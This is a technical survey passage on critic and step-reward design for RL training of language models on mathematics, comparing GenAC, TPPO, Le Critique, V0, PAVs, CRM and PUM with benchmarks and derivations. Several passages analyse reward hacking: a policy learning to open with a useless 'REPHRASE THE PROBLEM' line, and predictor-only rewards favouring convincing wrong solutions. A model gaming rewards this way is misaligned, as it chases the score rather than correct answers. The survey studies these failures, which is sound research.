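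Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested only whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the success rate, which they measured at nine points in each attempt with 128 rollouts per point. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the two moved in the same direction 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, about as often as expected by chance. In one attempt, the policy correctly derived sin²x = 0 and then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The measured success rate fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

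Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call the problem *value flattening*. The true success probability often jumps between neighbouring steps, but the critic's predictions stay nearly level throughout an attempt. They also found this flattening in a simulated maze, where they could compare the critic's predictions with known success probabilities. When they enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, the predictions became smoother and less accurate.

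With λ = 1, a critic's prediction errors add noise rather than bias. A critic whose predictions barely change during an attempt also gives nearly the same advantage to every token, as GRPO does.

### The argument from representation complexity

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger critics predict better. They froze one policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, tuning the learning rate for each size and repeating every run with ten random seeds. They compared the predictions with success rates measured at 14,190 prefixes. Critics of all sizes had similar errors, and at every size the error varied sharply with the seed.

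Their explanation is that some success probabilities take more consecutive steps of computation than the critic can perform. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all tokens at once, so longer text or wider layers add parallel work but no more sequential steps. A fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, the problems that circuits of constant depth and reasonable size can compute. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. Most theorists believe that P is larger than TC⁰. If so, such a transformer can't solve the hardest problems in P, called P-complete. One example is computing the output of a large circuit of logic gates, where each gate can be evaluated only after the gates that feed into it.

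*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs a family of decision problems in which computing the value of a state is P-complete. No critic of fixed depth can represent these values for problems of every size, however many parameters it has. A model that writes a chain of thought does not have this limit, because it can build on the intermediate results it has written. With enough written steps, it can solve any problem in P.

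This proof covers worst cases and carries over to real training only loosely. It concerns the value under the *best possible* policy, whereas a critic predicts the success of the current policy, which may be much simpler to represent. If the policy is too weak to solve any of the problems, its success probability is zero everywhere, and any network can represent that. The proof also applies to exact values as problems grow without limit. It doesn't give the error of a network with dozens of layers on a competition problem with a solution of a few thousand tokens, where a rough estimate would already help. A short chain of thought doesn't remove the difficulty altogether, because an exact success probability is an average over more possible continuations than any critic can work through in a few hundred tokens. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory assumes longer reasoning than is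 practical.

Their own experiment only partly fits the argument. A limit on what the network can represent would explain why larger critics were no better, but not why the seed mattered so much, since the seed changes where training starts, not what the network can represent. Differences between seeds suggest that training often fails to find the best weights available.

### The case for blaming the training

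Li and colleagues improved the standard critic without giving it any more computation. They start from the fact that every token of an attempt has the same training target, the final reward R. The critic's average squared error over an attempt therefore splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = (\bar v-R)^2+\text{Var}(v)$$

Here v̄ is the critic's average prediction in the attempt, and Var(v) is the variance of those predictions. The variance term penalises any change in the prediction within the attempt. In the failed fraction attempt, the correct predictions of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.10 give a loss of 0.177, while a constant 0.367 gives 0.134. Over many attempts the correct values still have the lowest loss, as they do for any predictor trained on copied outcomes. So the penalty doesn't change what the critic would learn from unlimited data, but it may slow the learning. Li and colleagues add that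 neighbouring tokens have almost the same prefix, so they produce almost the same update. This adds little information and pulls the predictions for those tokens together.

Their remedy is to train the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each attempt, plus a fourth near the end of long attempts, though the critic still makes a prediction at every token. With this method, a four-billion-parameter policy averaged 45.6% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.6% for ordinary PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. An eight-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.5%, compared with 48.5% for PPO and 47.9% for GRPO.

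The explanation is less convincing than the result. Three randomly placed points also remove most of the penalty and are usually far apart, yet they gave 36.6%, slightly worse than training at every token. Something about the fixed positions must matter that neither part of the theory explains.

Other evidence also points to training. In exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, *T1* changed only the ratio of the critic's learning rate to the policy's, from 10 to 20, and the critic's explained variance rose from −39 to +0.11. A value of −39 means that the variance of the critic's errors was 40 times that of the rewards. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes a test that separates the two explanations. It trains a model on 1,460 problems that the model can already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward, and a failure must come from the optimisation.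 In this test, lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 made one variant of PPO unstable again. In *EasyPPO* (2026), training the critic more steadily on programming problems raised its explained variance, and the policy's reward kept rising.

Both explanations may be partly right. The training results show that the standard design can do better than it usually does, but they don't show that it can match a critic that reasons.

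### GenAC: a critic that writes out its reasoning

Shan and colleagues built such a critic and called the method GenAC, for Generative Actor-Critic. It works as follows:

1. A program cuts the policy's attempt into segments of about 120 tokens, at full stops and line breaks outside formulas.
2. After each segment, the critic receives the problem and the solution so far. The prompt also gives the policy's size and its recent average success, for example that an eight-billion-parameter model succeeds on 29% of problems.
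3. The critic writes about 300 tokens of reasoning. The prompt asks it to judge the difficulty of the problem, infer the policy's ability from the partial solution, and look for progress, errors or confusion.
4. It ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10 to get the prediction v.

The critic first learns the format from examples written by GPT-5. It then learns by reinforcement learning while the policy stays frozen. Its reward for each prediction is

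$$1-(r-v)^2$$

where r is the actual result of the attempt, 1 or 0. Suppose the true success probability is 0.60, as after step 1 of the fraction problem. A critic that answers 6 gets 0.84 when the attempt succeeds and 0.64 when it fails, or 0.76 on average. One that always answers 10 gets 1 or 0, and averages 0.60. The average reward is highest when v equals the success probability, for the same reason that squared error is lowest there. The whole-number scale costs little accuracy overall, since rounding moves a prediction by at most 0.05. On very hard problems, however, it hides progress, because a rise from 0.01 to 0.04 rounds to no change at all.

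After this training, the critic and the policy learn together. The policy's advantages use λ = 1, so the critic only supplies a baseline.

The trained GenAC critic had a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.067 for the standard critic in a similar test. GPT-5, given the same prompt as the GenAC critic but no training, had an error of 0.129. It can probably judge the mathematics better than either critic, but it wasn't trained on how often this policy recovers from a mistake. The GenAC critic also wrote out its reasoning before it was trained on the policy's real outcomes, but its error was then 0.137, so reasoning helped only after that training. Without the information about the policy, the trained critic's error rose to 0.058, so that information accounts for almost half of its lead over the standard critic. The trained critic's error also fell steadily with size and varied much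 less between seeds.

An advantage depends on comparing possible next steps, so Shan and colleagues also tested how well critics rank them. They sampled several candidate segments from the same point and checked how often each critic gave its highest score to the segment with the highest measured success rate.

| Candidates | Random choice | Standard critic | GenAC critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
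| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

Even a perfect critic would score below 100% here, because the measured rates come from 32 rollouts and the best candidates are often nearly tied.

In the training runs, the better predictions made only a small difference to the policy. Every method started from Qwen3-8B-Base and trained for 200 steps.

| Benchmark | GRPO | VC-PPO | VC-PPO, mean of three runs | GenAC |
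|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 71.3 | 74.5 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 87.2 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.9 | 21.7 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.9 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Minerva | 42.1 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.3 |
| Average | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 51.9 |

GenAC's average is 1.5 points above VC-PPO, the repaired version of PPO, and 1.7 above GRPO. Nearly 90% of the lead over VC-PPO comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so four points there is little more than one problem. Shan and colleagues ran GenAC once but repeated VC-PPO with two more seeds, and the best of those runs averaged 51.2%. Compared with the mean of the three VC-PPO runs, GenAC is one point ahead on average and slightly behind on three of the six benchmarks. These results are weak evidence that GenAC trains a better policy, although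 there is good evidence that it predicts better.

The critic writes about two and a half times as many tokens as the policy. Shan and colleagues estimate that an iteration takes 2.1 times the compute of PPO, or 3.8 times that of GRPO. They did not test how well GRPO performs with the same compute. They calculate that scoring five points per attempt instead of 33 would reduce the compute to about twice that of GRPO, but they did not test how this affects accuracy.

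### TPPO: a critic that adds up changes

The TPPO critic writes no reasoning. Wang and colleagues address the failure in the sin²x example by changing only how the critic's outputs become predictions. A standard critic is not designed to link one prediction to the next, so after a serious mistake it has to lower its estimate and then arrive at a similarly low estimate at every later token.

TPPO links them through *log-odds*. The odds of success are V/(1 − V), and the log-odds are their logarithm. By Bayes' rule, when the policy adds token a_t to the prefix s_t, the log-odds change by

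$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

The numerator is the probability of this token among attempts that share the prefix and eventually succeed, and the denominator is the same probability among those that fail. The formula also works for whole steps. In the fraction problem, step 1 raises V from 0.40 to 0.60, so the odds go from 0.67 to 1.5. This step must therefore be 2.25 times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones, and the log-odds rise by 0.81. The slip in step 2 lowers V to 0.10, so it is 13.5 times as common among failures, and the log-odds fall by 2.60.

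Since these changes simply add up, the TPPO critic outputs one number f at each position and predicts

$$\hat V_t=\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\right)$$

where the logistic function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The first output is the estimate for the question alone, and each later one is a change. When the critic detects the slip, it needs to output −2.60 only once, and every later prediction stays low until something raises it again. Training uses the final outcome as before, with the cross-entropy loss at every position. No one has to label the individual changes. Each output affects all later predictions, so its training signal is the sum of their errors.

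The standard critic could in principle produce the same predictions. TPPO only changes how easy they are to learn, so any gain from it is further evidence that training is part of the problem.

Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on the same frozen policy with the same loss, to test the design alone. The standard critic got the direction of change right 50.7% of the time, and the TPPO critic 52.7%. When they counted only changes larger than their standard error, the figures were 51.1% and 53.9%. The difference looks real, but the TPPO critic still gets the direction wrong almost half the time. When critic and policy were trained together, TPPO's lead grew to between 4 and 7 points.

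They also report that TPPO's advantages have the right sign 15 to 20 points more often, but this is weak evidence of how well it follows the reasoning. With λ = 1, the advantage is the outcome minus the prediction. Because σ keeps TPPO's predictions between 0 and 1, its advantages are positive for every success and negative for every failure, even when the predictions are poor. The standard critic can predict values below 0 or above 1, which can give the advantage the wrong sign.

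The effect on the policy was much larger than these accuracies would suggest:

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16.3 | 19.0 | 19.9 |

The numbers for the Qwen models are average accuracies over seven mathematics benchmarks. TPPO also did better with a single attempt per question, where GRPO has no group of attempts to compare, and its average score on programming problems was seven points higher than PPO's.

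Weak comparison runs probably explain some of this. Li and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO and got 48.5% on much the same benchmarks, higher than TPPO's 45.9%, though they used different training problems. On one programming benchmark, PPO training lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 57.6%, which accounts for part of TPPO's 15-point lead there. VAPO, which had greatly outperformed PPO in its developers' tests, was slightly worse than PPO on the smaller Qwen model here. An independent comparison against a well-tuned PPO would show how much the new critic adds.

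Wang and colleagues' ablation supports the accumulation itself. Switching the standard critic to cross-entropy loss helped somewhat, and accumulating the outputs helped more. Accumulation with the usual squared error failed early in training.

### Le Critique: a critic that sees the answer

A critic exists only during training, so it can use information the policy will never have. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives its critic a reference solution or the policy's other attempts at the same question. The idea comes from robotics, where critics have used the full state of a simulator while the robot's policy used only camera images.

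In the fraction problem, a critic that is given the answer, 14, can substitute it into each line. Step 1 holds, because 14/35 is 2/5. Step 2 doesn't, because 5x is 70 and 6x − 7 is 77. The critic finds the error without solving the equation, but it still has to estimate how often the policy would correct it.

One might worry that the answer leaks into the policy's training. With λ = 1 it doesn't, on average. A baseline drops out of the expected gradient as long as it doesn't depend on the policy's choice of token, and this remains true if the critic sees extra information z, provided that

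$$z \perp a_t \mid s_t$$

Given the prefix s_t, z must not help predict the policy's next token a_t. A reference solution meets this condition because it is fixed before the attempt begins and the policy can't see it. The attempt's final result doesn't meet it, because that result depends on the tokens the policy picks.

The critic's input can include other attempts at the same question, along with their rewards, if the policy sampled them independently. It must not include anything computed from the current attempt's reward, such as its rank in the group. Attempts that branch off from the current one partway through would also violate the condition, because they contain the current attempt's earlier tokens and would reveal them to a critic that is supposed to predict before the policy chooses them. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* tested a related violation and found that training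 went substantially worse when the baseline used features of the attempt being judged.

Neither kind of information changes the success probability, because the question already determines the answer and independent attempts can't affect how this one ends. Having z only makes the probability easier to work out. This fits the complexity argument, since a reference solution supplies the result of a long computation that the critic would otherwise have to do in one pass.

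Venkatraman and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on three kinds of task and compared critics that differed only in the information they received. The better-informed critic received the answer on a mixture of generated reasoning puzzles, and the solved grid on Sudoku, where the policy fills one cell per turn. On CodeIO, where the policy predicts the input or output of a program, it received three other attempts and their rewards. The better-informed critic led to higher reward in every case. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where judging a move without the solution requires working out whether the rest of the grid can still be completed. It was smallest on the reasoning puzzles with eight attempts per question. The critic's explained variance followed the same pattern. On CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, but the informed one did better.

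These are rewards on training tasks, averaged over two or three seeds, not scores on separate tests. The critics also needed two machines of eight GPUs each on top of the two to four that the group-average runs used. Comparing the two critics is fair because they used the same compute, but comparing them with the group average is less fair.

For tasks without a reference solution, or with a critic that has not yet learned much, Venkatraman and colleagues propose a compromise called TETHER. Its baseline is

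$$(1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}}+\rho\,\hat V$$

where R̄_others is the average reward of the other attempts in the group and V̂ is the critic's prediction. The weight ρ starts at 0, and after each batch the program moves it towards the value that would have predicted the rewards best. It applies the new weight only to the next batch, so that no attempt's reward enters its own baseline. TETHER did better than the ordinary critic alone on all four tasks they tried, but on Sudoku it remained below the plain group average.

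In another test on the reasoning puzzles, lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved results with both kinds of critic. At that setting, the final reward still has 40% of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token attempt. Many earlier comparisons tried only 0.95 and 1, so they would have missed this range. But any λ below 1 lets the critic's errors bias the gradient again, including errors in how it uses the answer.

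### V₀: predicting from the question alone

All these critics have to keep learning as the policy changes. *$V_0$* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing the policy in the input. Its model takes a new question and a list of earlier questions, each marked with whether the policy solved it, and estimates the chance that the policy will solve the new one. When the policy improves, the list changes and the model's weights stay the same. A language model turns each question into a vector, and a second network, built for tables of data, compares the new question with those on the list.

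Early versions of V₀ could reduce their loss just by learning that a policy with many past successes usually succeeds, whatever the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a loss that compares two questions for the same policy, one solved and one failed, so that knowing the policy's overall strength doesn't help. During GRPO training of three different policies, V₀ separated solved from failed questions with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91. An ordinary critic scored 0.83 to 0.90 overall, but only 0.64 to 0.73 in the first pass through the data, when it had trained on little data from the policy.

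V₀ predicts only before the reasoning begins, so it can't distinguish a good step from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues use it to decide how many attempts to give each question, since questions that the policy always or never solves give GRPO no training signal. A follow-up, *$V_{0.5}$* (2026), forms the baseline by combining V₀'s prediction with the results of a few attempts, which kept the policy's updates smaller and steadier in size than in GRPO.

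## Using the change in prediction as a reward for each step

With a baseline, the policy still receives its whole reward at the end of the attempt. A predictor can also supply a reward at every step, so that the policy learns directly which steps helped. Some natural versions of this reward are equivalent to a baseline, and others train the policy to raise the predicted chance of a correct answer instead of getting the answer right.

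### A good step and a good position

The simplest step reward is the prediction after the step, but this mixes the quality of the step with the quality of the position that the policy was already in. In the failed fraction attempt, the mistake in step 2 lowered the success probability from 0.60 to 0.10, yet it would still receive a reward of +0.10. The distortion is larger across questions. A mistake that lowers the success probability from 0.95 to 0.70 on an easy question would receive a higher reward than the key idea that raises it from 0.05 to 0.50 on a hard question.

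Adding up the rewards makes this worse because it encourages padding. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with all the rewards that follow it, so a policy that restates its equation five times at a success probability of 0.60 receives a total reward of 3.0 without making progress.

*Rewarding Progress* describes the same confusion in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. In its example, one step lowers the policy's chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. A search that compares raw predictions keeps the first step and discards the second.

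Using the change in prediction as the reward removes the effect of position. The three steps of the fraction attempt receive rewards equal to their advantages, +0.20, −0.50 and −0.10, and restating the equation receives zero.

### What the shaping theorem guarantees

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards one can add to a problem without changing its best policy. Their *potential-based shaping* starts from any score Φ of the state, which they call the potential, and rewards each action with the change in that score. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, write the new reward as

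$$R'(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where γ discounts later rewards and is usually 1 for language models. The theorem says that any policy that is best under R′ is also best under R. This holds for every Φ, so a poor predictor can slow the training down but can't change what the best policy is.

With γ = 1, the reason is simple arithmetic. Each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the changes over an attempt of T steps add up to the last score minus the first:

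$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first score depends only on the question, so the policy can't influence it. The guarantee holds only if the last score, Φ(s_T), is the same for every finished attempt, and it is usually set to zero. The step that completes the answer then earns the outcome reward minus the previous prediction. In the failed fraction attempt, that step earns 0 − 0.10 = −0.10, and the total is −0.40. If the policy instead doubles the 7 correctly, reaches a success probability of 0.95 and gives the right answer, its steps earn +0.20, +0.35 and +0.05, for a total of +0.60. Both totals equal the outcome reward minus the first score, 0.40.

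Such a reward adds little. The same sum, taken over the rewards from any prefix s_t onward, is R − Φ(s_t), so an algorithm that credits each step with all the rewards that follow it computes exactly the advantages it would get by using Φ as a baseline, the λ = 1 case of GAE.

Many methods keep the predictor's score at the final state instead of setting it to zero. This would do no harm if the predictor always scored right and wrong answers correctly, because the total reward would be 2R minus a constant. But suppose it gives 0.9 to a convincing wrong solution and 0.6 to a messy correct one, and the changes in prediction are weighted by c relative to the outcome reward. Ignoring the constant, the wrong solution gets 0.9c and the correct one gets 1 + 0.6c, so the wrong one gets more once c exceeds about 3.3. If training drops the outcome reward, the changes add up to the last prediction minus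 a constant, so the policy is trained only to maximise that prediction. Setting the last prediction to zero would then give every attempt the same total, leaving the policy nothing to learn from.

Keeping the final score in the total reward can still leave the best policies unchanged if success always gets the highest score. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) use a reference solution instead of a predictor. A language model extracts intermediate results from the solution, and the potential is the number of these that an attempt has reached. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching all of them, so a policy can take a different route without losing reward. They prove that the best policies are the same as under the outcome reward if some policy can always reach the answer.

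That condition matters because, with ten intermediate results, a policy that solves half of its attempts and makes no progress in the rest earns 5 on average, while one that always reaches nine results but never finishes earns 9. But rewarding each segment makes failed attempts informative. If the policy reaches each of n results with probability p once it has the prerequisites, the signal-to-noise ratio of the outcome-only gradient shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). At p = 0.9, that factor is 0.59 for 10 results and 0.005 for 100. With a reward for each segment, the ratio falls no faster than 1/log n under the proof's assumptions.

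### Process advantage verifiers

In October 2024, *Rewarding Progress* proposed measuring each step's progress with a prover, a policy that may differ from the one in training. The prover's advantage for a step is the change in the prover's own success probability:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - V^{\mu}(s_h)$$

Here μ is the prover, s_h is the prefix before step h, a_h is the step, and Q is the success probability just after the step. A *process advantage verifier* (PAV) is a model that predicts this advantage. The training objective adds it to the outcome reward with a weight α:

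$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] + \alpha \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim d_h^{\text{old}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a_h \sim \pi}\left[A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

The symbol d_h^old stands for the prefixes that the policy visited before the update. In the resulting policy gradient, the term that makes step a_h more likely has the weight

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)$$

which the paper calls the *effective reward*. The first part is the policy's own success probability after the step, and the attempt's outcome is an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of it.

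The fixed prefixes are essential. Suppose training treated exact prover advantages as ordinary rewards and added them up over the attempt. After the last step the prover has nothing left to write, so its success probability equals R, and the sum is

$$\sum_h A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = R - V^{\mu}(s_0)$$

With any prover, this is the outcome reward minus a constant for the question. The total reward would be (1 + α)R − αV^μ(s_0). The expected gradient would be 1 + α times the outcome-only gradient, so the prover would not affect the direction of learning.

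With the prefixes fixed, a step gets credit only for its own change. The update doesn't account for a different step leading to different later prefixes, so the later changes no longer cancel the prover's contribution to the reward. A prover other than the policy can therefore change the direction of the expected gradient. If the prover is the policy itself, the direction is the same as with the outcome reward alone, because both parts of the effective reward then rank the steps identically.

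Rewarding progress under a different prover can also change the optimal policy for the worse, because the shaping theorem no longer applies. Suppose that, from some prefix, the policy succeeds 50% of the time if it tries small numbers and 30% of the time if it tries an algebraic substitution, which it often gets wrong. A more skilled prover succeeds 60% of the time after the first choice and 90% after the second. Compared with trying small numbers, the substitution scores 0.20 lower on the policy's own success rate and 0.30 higher on the prover's, so with α = 1 the update favours the substitution. This helps if the policy later learns to do the substitution correctly, but otherwise it lowers the policy's success rate.

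### Choosing the prover

A useful prover must succeed after some of the policy's steps and fail after others, because a prover that always or never succeeds gives every step an advantage of zero.

*Best-of-K* gives a simple family of provers. From each prefix, the policy writes K continuations, and the prover succeeds if at least one is correct. If one continuation succeeds with probability Q, the prover's success probability is

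$$Q^{\mu} = 1 - (1 - Q)^K$$

A predictor trained on the policy's own success can supply the values for any K without further rollouts. The table shows the difference between the prover's values for two alternative steps from the same prefix.

| Policy's success after each step | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
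| 0.70 and 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In the middle row, four continuations double the contrast between the steps, while 32 almost eliminate it because the prover nearly always succeeds after either step. The best K is larger for harder questions. The formula never reverses the order of two steps, so a best-of-K prover ranks them in the same order as the policy. It only gives more weight to differences between steps on hard prefixes and less on easy ones.

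*Rewarding Progress* also offers a theorem about one small update with exact values. The theorem puts the improvement at no less than a multiple of two terms added together: the variance of the prover's advantages over the policy's possible steps, and the average product of the prover's and the policy's advantages. The printed proof loses a minus sign, however. Calculating the effect directly, with α = 1 and a small learning rate η, gives

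$$\text{improvement} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\text{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^{\pi}\right) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^{\pi}A^{\mu}\right)\right]$$

The outcome reward alone produces the variance term, so the prover contributes only the product. That product is large when the prover separates the steps clearly and tends to prefer the steps that suit the policy. The paper's two criteria for a good prover therefore still hold, but separating the steps clearly doesn't help if the prover's preferences are unrelated to the policy's. Where the policy almost always fails, its advantages are close to zero, and even an ideal prover barely raises the success rate in one update. Any larger benefit has to build up over many updates, as the policy reaches better prefixes and learns to finish from them.

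### The experiments of 2024

The cleanest test of the prover is a toy task in which a small network must produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. Both training runs used nearly exact values, so errors in a learned predictor did not affect the results. With a prover of medium strength, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, and the paper reports a tenfold gain in sample efficiency over outcome rewards. Much weaker or stronger provers gave no benefit.

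*Rewarding Progress* trained Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters on MATH. The PAVs were nine-billion-parameter models trained on more than 300,000 prefixes, with 20 rollouts per prefix. The step rewards were weighted heavily, with α = 5 for the smaller policy and α = 3 for the larger. Compared with training on outcome rewards alone, both policies finished over 7% more accurate and reached a given accuracy about six times faster.

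The trained policies also kept more variety. With up to 128 attempts per question, the smaller policy solved over 7% more questions at least once than the outcome-only policy. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-only policy solved fewer questions than the model did before reinforcement learning, probably because outcome rewards penalize every step of a failed attempt, including promising ones. The prover's advantages still reward steps that made progress.

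The researchers tried two provers, early versions of the two- and nine-billion-parameter models, which they did not update during training. The smaller prover worked better for both policies, even though the policies overtook both provers within a few updates, so a weak prover can help a stronger policy. In beam search, however, the nine-billion-parameter prover was best for the two-billion-parameter policy, and a 27-billion-parameter prover was best for the nine-billion-parameter policy. Size alone seems to be a poor guide to how well a prover will work.

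These runs don't show how much of the gain comes from using a different prover. The best prover for the smaller policy was an earlier version of that policy, so at the start the two must have had similar advantages. By the argument above, such a prover hardly changes the direction of the expected gradient. But a predicted advantage is much less noisy than a final outcome, and VinePPO's results show that reducing noise alone can speed up training considerably. A run with equally good predictions of the current policy's own advantages would separate the effect of the different prover from the effect of less noise.

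In the paper, rewarding the raw success probability of a strong prover, Q^μ, instead of its advantage taught the policy to begin every answer with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and the policy often went on to fail. The line earned a high reward because the prover could solve the question after it, but its advantage was about zero because the prover could solve the question just as well without it. In theory, the two rewards lead to the same update if training considers every possible step at a prefix, because they differ by the same amount for every step. Real training samples only a few steps, so a large positive reward reinforces whichever ones come up, and the policy settled on a useless step before it found a better one.

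The training setup was small by current standards, with answers of at most 512 tokens and 32 attempts per update. The papers on the three newer methods below compare them with other reward models but not with PAVs, so their results don't show whether the sixfold speed-up holds for later models.

### Training on the predictor's verdict

Zhang and colleagues derive a step reward from the shaping formula in a method they call *conditional reward modeling* (CRM). Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. The probability that the reasoning is still intact after step t is then

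$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1 - h(k)\right)$$

They take log S(t) as the potential, so the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). In the fraction attempt, if the model assigns an h of 0.05 to the correct equation and 0.90 to the slip, the rewards for those two steps are −0.05 and −2.30.

In CRM, no step can earn a reward above zero. A brilliant idea and an empty restatement both get about 0, and only errors lower the reward. By its formula, S(t) is the chance that nothing has gone fatally wrong so far, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Before the first step, S(t) equals 1 however hard the question is. CRM therefore measures something closer to whether the steps are sound than to how likely the model is to succeed.

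The model learns from the final outcomes of Math-Shepherd's solutions and the position of the first bad step in each. Training it with fewer positions sharply lowered its accuracy when it chose among 128 solutions to each problem in the 500-problem MATH sample, from 56.6% with all the positions to 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 problems. The averages below are over six mathematics benchmarks.

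| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 43.7 |
| Standard PRM only | 36.9 |
| CRM only | 48.5 |
| CRM and answer check | 49.7 |

Surprisingly, CRM used alone did better than the answer check. Without the answer check, the step rewards add up to log S(T), the model's score for the finished solution, and the shaping theorem offers no protection because there is no outcome reward to preserve. The policy was trained only to raise that score, which was reliable enough for accuracy to improve.

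The size of CRM's lead over the answer check is uncertain, partly because each policy answered the 30 problems of AIME 2024 only once. The answer-check policy solved 9, the CRM policy 13, and the policy with both rewards 10. Without that benchmark, CRM's lead falls from 4.9 points to 3.2. The answer-check run also sampled only four attempts per question, so many groups of attempts were probably all correct or all wrong and gave no training signal.

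A variant that used 1 − h(t) as the reward, without the logarithm, averaged only 36.8%. Its rewards are always positive and are not changes in a potential, so extra steps can raise the total. This is some evidence that the form of the reward matters as well as the quality of the model. However, the variant's scores on four of the six benchmarks are identical to those of another failed variant, which may be a copying error.

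### Several provers at once

*From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, June 2026) replaces the single prover with six small models that average about two billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues define the *gain* of a prefix as a model's success rate when it continues from the prefix minus its success rate on the bare question. Each model generates eight rollouts per prefix. They put the six models' gains on a common scale and average them.

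They then train a *Prefix Utility Model* (PUM) on 280,000 pairs of prefixes, each pair from the same problem, to score the prefix with the higher average gain above the other. During reinforcement learning, they cut each attempt into at most eight segments. Every token in a segment gets half the change in score as its advantage. As with PAVs, later changes don't count towards earlier segments.

The comparison with the bare question, which gives the method its name, has no effect on this reward. The success rate without any prefix is the same before and after a segment, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

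$$\left[q(p_t) - q(\emptyset)\right] - \left[q(p_{t-1}) - q(\emptyset)\right] = q(p_t) - q(p_{t-1})$$

Here q(p_t) is a model's success rate from the prefix after segment t, and q(∅) is its success rate from the question alone. The q(∅) term cancels in the training pairs for the same reason. PUM therefore differs from a PAV in its group of provers and its training on comparisons.

Using a group of models seems a sensible way to handle the choice of prover, because when some always succeed or always fail, the success rates of others may still differ between two steps. Zhou and colleagues found that models with similar success rates agreed more closely about which prefixes were useful. They also trained two PUMs, one giving more weight to the weak models and the other to the strong ones. The PUM weighted toward weak models was better at choosing solutions from an eight-billion-parameter Llama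 model, and the one weighted toward strong models was better for a stronger 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. This fits the idea that a prover should be reasonably close to the policy in ability, although Zhou and colleagues did not test the two versions in reinforcement learning.

For reinforcement learning they used Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. GRPO with only the answer check averaged 55.2% across the benchmarks.

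| Source of step rewards | With answer check (%) | Without answer check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 53.6 | 47.9 |
| PQM | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| PUM | 58.1 | 57.2 |

PQM is an earlier model that estimates the value of each prefix. The comparison with PQM is the most informative because Zhou and colleagues trained it on the same pool of prefixes as PUM and also rewarded the policy with the change in its score. Adding PQM's changes to the answer check lowered performance by six points, while adding PUM's raised it by almost three. Taking the difference between two predictions removes the effect of position from the reward, but it can't correct predictions that move in the wrong direction.

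Most of PUM's gain over plain GRPO comes from the 500-problem MATH sample, where accuracy was 76.6% with GRPO and 80.4% with PUM. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, accuracy was slightly lower with PUM.

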